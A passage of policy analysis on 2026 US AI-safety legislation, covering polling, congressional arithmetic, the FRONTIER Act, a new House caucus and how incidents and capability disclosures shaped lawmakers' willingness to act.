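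Segerie distinguishes the worries people raise themselves from those they agree with only when a pollster mentions them. AI barely appeared in most polls that asked about the country's main problems, Segerie notes, though mentions were rising fast. So an official can expect voters to approve of a law on loss of control, but not many to punish a failure to pass one.

Safety advocates gained allies in November whose main demands differ from theirs. Congress could calm much of the anger without constraining AI models. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from costs caused by data centres. Local bans may make computing power slower or more expensive for developers to obtain, but companies can build in another state, and the bans don't require anyone to test a model.

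### Congress in December

By early December Congress had passed none of these powers. AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law, or on whether federal rules should override the states'. In September Semafor had reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, were preparing a bill, and described it as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it dealt with catastrophic biological and nuclear risks, a narrower list than the one in Anthropic's draft.

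The new majorities are large but can't pass a safety law alone. If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, which lets a Senate minority block a vote. To override a veto, it would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. The White House's plan for AI legislation, published in March, covers children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education. A Democratic bill that kept to those subjects might win Trump's signature, but it would do little about catastrophic risk.

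Bipartisan support is growing from a small base. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. One of its three chairs is Moran, the Republican sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. The caucus plans to help write bills and to investigate quickly when an AI system fails. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.

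### Whether events made the difference

Legislators seem to have been willing to act without waiting for an accident. California and New York passed their laws in 2025, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the draft behind the FRONTIER Act in June 2026, a month before the year's best-known incident, the attack on Hugging Face.

But Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democratic partner. According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that the announcement of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cyberattacks had motivated her to join him. The company described this dangerous ability before anyone had used it to cause a disaster. Such disclosures can sometimes prompt legislators to act as an accident would, with much less harm.

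The incidents then made a wider range of proposals feasible. thezvi thinks a power to halt a developer's internal use of a model was a "complete non-starter" before the Hugging Face attack. By October, a leading developer was putting that power in a draft bill. Florida had sued OpenAI in June, so its attorney general could add the summer's incidents to an existing case within weeks. Officials who wanted to act within days on Fable 5 in June had no suitable power ready, so they used export law. Their order aimed the restriction at foreigners, although anyone could exploit the weakness that prompted it.

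These cases are evidence that preparation and events work together, but only weak evidence. Congress always has draft bills on nearly every subject, so someone will usually have written one before any given accident. A better test would compare similar incidents in places with and without experienced advocates, and only a rough version of that comparison is possible for 2026. It does show that the size of the event did not determine the response by itself. After the same summer of break-ins, the president signed an accord that no court can enforce, while Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from building new models.
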